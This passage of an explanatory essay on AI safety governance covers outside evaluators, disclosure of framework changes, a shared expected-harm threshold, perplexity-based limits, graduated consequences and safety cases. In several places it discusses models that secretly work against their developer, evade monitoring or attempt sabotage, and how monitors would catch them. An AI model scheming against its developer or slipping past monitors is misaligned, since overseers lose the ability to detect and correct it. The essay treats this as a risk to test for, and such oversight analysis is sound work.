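OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. But thezvi points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of the four assessments examines whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. An outside check on thresholds would have to examine this.

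There are good reasons for some of the limits. Information that shows how risky a model is can also be a trade secret, and an evaluator could take it to a rival. One principle described in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) is that developers should have time to fix findings before publication. This is sensible because publishing a security flaw before the company has fixed it could help attackers.

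In a three-week pilot at OpenAI, METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, found several gaps in the company's monitoring of its AI agents. They gave OpenAI a 61-page report but had agreed to publish only a broad summary, and they could not disclose what OpenAI had redacted, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The pilot is good evidence that outsiders with access find problems, but it gives much less reason to expect that the public will learn the details.

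Developers also choose their evaluators and sometimes pay them, whereas the Gujarat trial assigned auditors at random and paid them from a central fund. According to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026), Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it and acknowledges that pooled or government funding would be better.

Assessments can also be too slow. Apollo's work at OpenAI will take four months, but OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days after GPT-6 Astra. An assessment that takes longer than the time between releases can improve the company's methods, but it will often arrive too late to affect the release of the model it describes.

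### Listing every change

A developer can avoid all the remedies so far by revising its framework to change the threshold, and readers may not notice. California requires developers to justify material changes, and the European code of practice requires them to send each update to the AI Office. Zhu argues that neither duty is enough, because a developer can justify a change without telling readers what changed. Zhu would require developers to list each material change to a commitment.

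In 2023, Anthropic committed to define ASL-4, its next level of safeguards, by the time it reached ASL-3. It then released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 without having done everything it originally promised. According to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, Anthropic's main version history did not explicitly flag that the commitment had been removed, although a marked-up copy linked from the same page discussed the change. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that its current policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4. However, the newer policy lacked the "warning sign evaluations" that were also part of the original promise.

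A marked-up copy shows every edit but does not separate changes to commitments from punctuation fixes, or indicate whether a commitment became stronger or weaker. An ordinary changelog can provide this information but omits some changes. In Zhu's small sample of eight revisions, developers that listed more separate items left a smaller share of changes unidentified, and the number of items mattered more than the length of the account. Publishing a marked-up copy with an itemized list would probably work best, because readers could check one against the other.

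Listing the changes is one of the easiest remedies, because the people revising a framework already have both versions. The list for a small revision could be very short. Zhu, for example, found five material changes between versions 3.0 and 3.1 of Anthropic's policy. Developers would still decide which changes were material unless a regulator defined the term. A duty to list changes might also favour vague frameworks, since a developer with 100 precise promises has more to report than one with ten loose ones. The duty would make it harder for developers to weaken their frameworks quietly, but it would not stop them from doing so openly.

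### Setting a common minimum

Even a transparent developer has a reason to loosen its threshold if its rivals have looser ones. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common minimum and a shared way of measuring whether a model has reached it. Companies could set stricter thresholds but not weaker ones.

Their first difficulty is that existing thresholds measure different things. Google DeepMind's cyberattack threshold depends on how much harm a model adds, while OpenAI's High level depends on what the model can do, so the same model could reach one and not the other. Anterola and colleagues translate both into expected harm. For each type of attack, they multiply the number of attempts per year (*N*), the chance that an attempt succeeds (*P*) and the harm from each success (*h*). They then subtract the harm that would have happened without AI:

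added harm = *N*₁*P*₁*h*₁ − *N*₀*P*₀*h*₀

where 1 stands for the world with the AI model and 0 for the world without it. They add up the results for all types of attack and multiply by a factor *s* for how the company releases the model. The factor is 1 for a model that anyone can use through the company's servers, less than 1 if only vetted users have access, and possibly more than 1 if anyone can download the weights and strip out the safeguards.

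Suppose criminals currently attempt some kind of attack 10,000 times a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success does $1 million of damage, for a total of $200 million. If a model raises attempts to 12,000 and the success rate to 3%, total damage rises to $360 million, so the model adds $160 million. With vetted access and an *s* of 0.1, it would add only $16 million. If the common minimum were $100 million, the model would cross it in a public release but not in a restricted one.

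The method requires developers to state their assumptions, but its result is very sensitive to them. If an attack has five steps that each succeed 80% of the time, the whole attack succeeds 33% of the time. At 90% per step, it succeeds 59% of the time. Anterola and colleagues describe their own values as illustrative guesses, to be replaced as better evidence comes in.

There is plenty of data on cybercrime. One estimate puts the damage at about $500 billion a year worldwide, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The FBI received reports of only $16.6 billion in losses in 2024, so a threshold based on reported losses would start from far too low a baseline. Models' capabilities can be measured with tests in which AI agents attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. These tests are repeatable, though success in a simulation is not the same as success against a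 real company.

The uncertainty is still far larger than the amounts that matter. California's law counts $1 billion of damage from a single incident as catastrophic, but that is 0.2% of the estimated yearly total, so nobody could tell from annual figures whether a model had added that much.

For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues found the evidence too limited to support any number. The formula requires estimates of how many people try each year, how often they succeed, how much harm they do, and how far AI changes each of these. Deliberate biological attacks are so rare that the historical record is little help in estimating the first two, and a laboratory test of whether AI helps a novice covers only some of the steps needed for an attack. A made-up number would be strict but meaningless. The method is still useful for identifying what researchers would need to find out.

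For automated AI research, they propose measuring the speed of progress rather than expected harm. Testers would choose a measure of AI progress, establish its normal trend and check whether a new model breaks that trend. They believe this would cover the language in all three leading companies' frameworks. Anthropic's experience suggests that this test would not settle every dispute, because the size of the apparent speed-up with Claude Mythos Preview depended heavily on the starting date. A common procedure would at least fix that date in advance.

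Someone also has to set the minimum. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a standards body by early 2027, according to thezvi. InfoCom's *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της AI* (2026) reports that lawyers have warned that coordination between leading developers could break American competition law if it restricts output. Amodei has suggested an exemption, which OpenAI's head of policy thinks is unnecessary. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the smaller rival Cohere, objects that the leaders could use the rules to protect their position. Companies negotiating a minimum might also settle on whatever the least careful of them will accept.

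### OpenAI's proposal for shared thresholds

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026) proposes another version of a common standard, in which all leading developers should prove their safeguards before passing each new level of capability. OpenAI also wants limits on how intelligent AI becomes relative to people. These limits could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. OpenAI points out that it paused training in September without knowing whether its rivals held themselves to anything comparable.

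The main measure would be *perplexity*, used alongside other tests. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A perplexity of 4 means the model is, on average, as unsure of what comes next as if it were choosing among four equally likely options.

Perplexity has an important advantage over most dangerous-capability tests because it depends much less on how hard testers work to draw out a skill. But it misses much of what better tools and techniques add. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admitted that perplexity does not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning and is hard to compare between companies. OpenAI calculated its published figures on its own internal code, so outsiders cannot check them. Perplexity is also only distantly related to any particular danger,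 so two models with the same figure could differ greatly in how much they know about viruses or how readily they deceive people.

OpenAI suggests making the first threshold's requirements depend on whether people can still monitor the models, which would fill the gap that Astra exposed in the Preparedness Framework. But the proposal does not give a number for the threshold, name anyone to verify it or explain what would happen to a developer that ignored it. OpenAI also concedes that interpreting the standards will "inevitably require some degree of judgment". So far, it has proposed writing thresholds but has not written any that a developer could pass or fail.

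Amodei proposed the same day that public agencies or licensed outsiders test models and have the power to block training or release. His version would have a clear enforcer but, unlike OpenAI's, would need legislation.

### Softening the cliff edge

A single limit gives a developer the strongest reason to cheat when its model narrowly fails. Suppose again that failing a 100-question test with a limit of 50% places a burden of 100 units on the developer. A graduated rule could replace this penalty with safeguards whose burden rises steadily from nothing at a score of 40% to 100 units at 60%. The table shows what one rerun would be worth to a developer that could keep the better of its two scores, assuming the first score equalled the model's true rate.

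| First score | Value of a rerun with a single limit | Value of a rerun with graduated consequences |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 0 | 8 |
| 51% | 42 | 10 |
| 55% | 16 | 10 |

Graduated consequences make developers whose models score just above the limit much less tempted to rerun the test, but they also give developers whose models would have passed comfortably a small reason to rerun it. They therefore work best with a rule that every run counts.

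Real frameworks have a few widely spaced levels, such as OpenAI's High and Critical, rather than a continuous scale. Early levels give a company time to build protections while doing so is still practical, as OpenAI's gradual preparations for Astra did. But the highest level can still be much harder to meet than the one before it. Anthropic could move from ASL-2 to ASL-3 with a lot of engineering, but saw no quick way to reach ASL-4.

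The other approach is to separate describing the risk from deciding what to do about it. Anthropic's risk reports do this, partly to relieve the pressure on staff to find that a model is below a threshold. A safety case connects the two more closely. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines one as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Developers of other dangerous technologies have long used safety cases, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) considers how AI companies could use them for decisions about development as well as release.

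A safety case breaks a general assurance into claims that people can challenge one by one. Apollo's assessment at OpenAI is structured this way. To support the conclusion that a model is not secretly working against the company, OpenAI would have to show that training did not reward such behaviour, that determined testing does not bring it out, that the model has not tried it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. The last claim would have been difficult to support for GPT-6 Astra, which had become harder to monitor. A safety case that relied on monitoring would have had to address that problem, which a threshold on hacking ability could not have revealed.

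OpenAI began using safety cases after the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a review before a model moves from research to internal use and again before public release, and says the new requirements slow releases. According to The Indian Express, the company still calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" because new abilities emerge at each level, making AI harder to analyse than an aircraft or a nuclear plant.

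### Does this bring back discretion?

Critics can fairly object that risk reports and safety cases restore the discretion that strict thresholds remove. A model can simply fail a test, but someone has to judge whether an argument is good enough, and if that person works for the developer, they face the same pressures as before. METR found the evidence in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report insufficient, for example, but only after the company had released the model.

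Graduated consequences are less open to this objection because each step can have its own strict test. People can still dispute which level a model reached, instead of whether it passed. OpenAI's leaders can also overrule their safety group.

But strict thresholds never fully removed discretion. xAI chose the 50% figure, and Anthropic decided what counted as a junior researcher. In a safety case, developers can at least write down their judgements so that outsiders can find weak steps in the reasoning.

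Developers could also put strict thresholds inside a safety case. Suppose the case depends on monitors catching at least 95% of simulated sabotage attempts. The developer could fix the test in advance, have outsiders run it and publish every result. If the monitors caught only 90%, that part of the argument would fail, and the developer would have to repair it before going ahead. Someone would still have to judge whether all the parts together make the model safe enough. Amodei's proposal would let public agencies or licensed testers make that judgement and block a release, whereas the evaluators now inside Anthropic and OpenAI can only report what they find.
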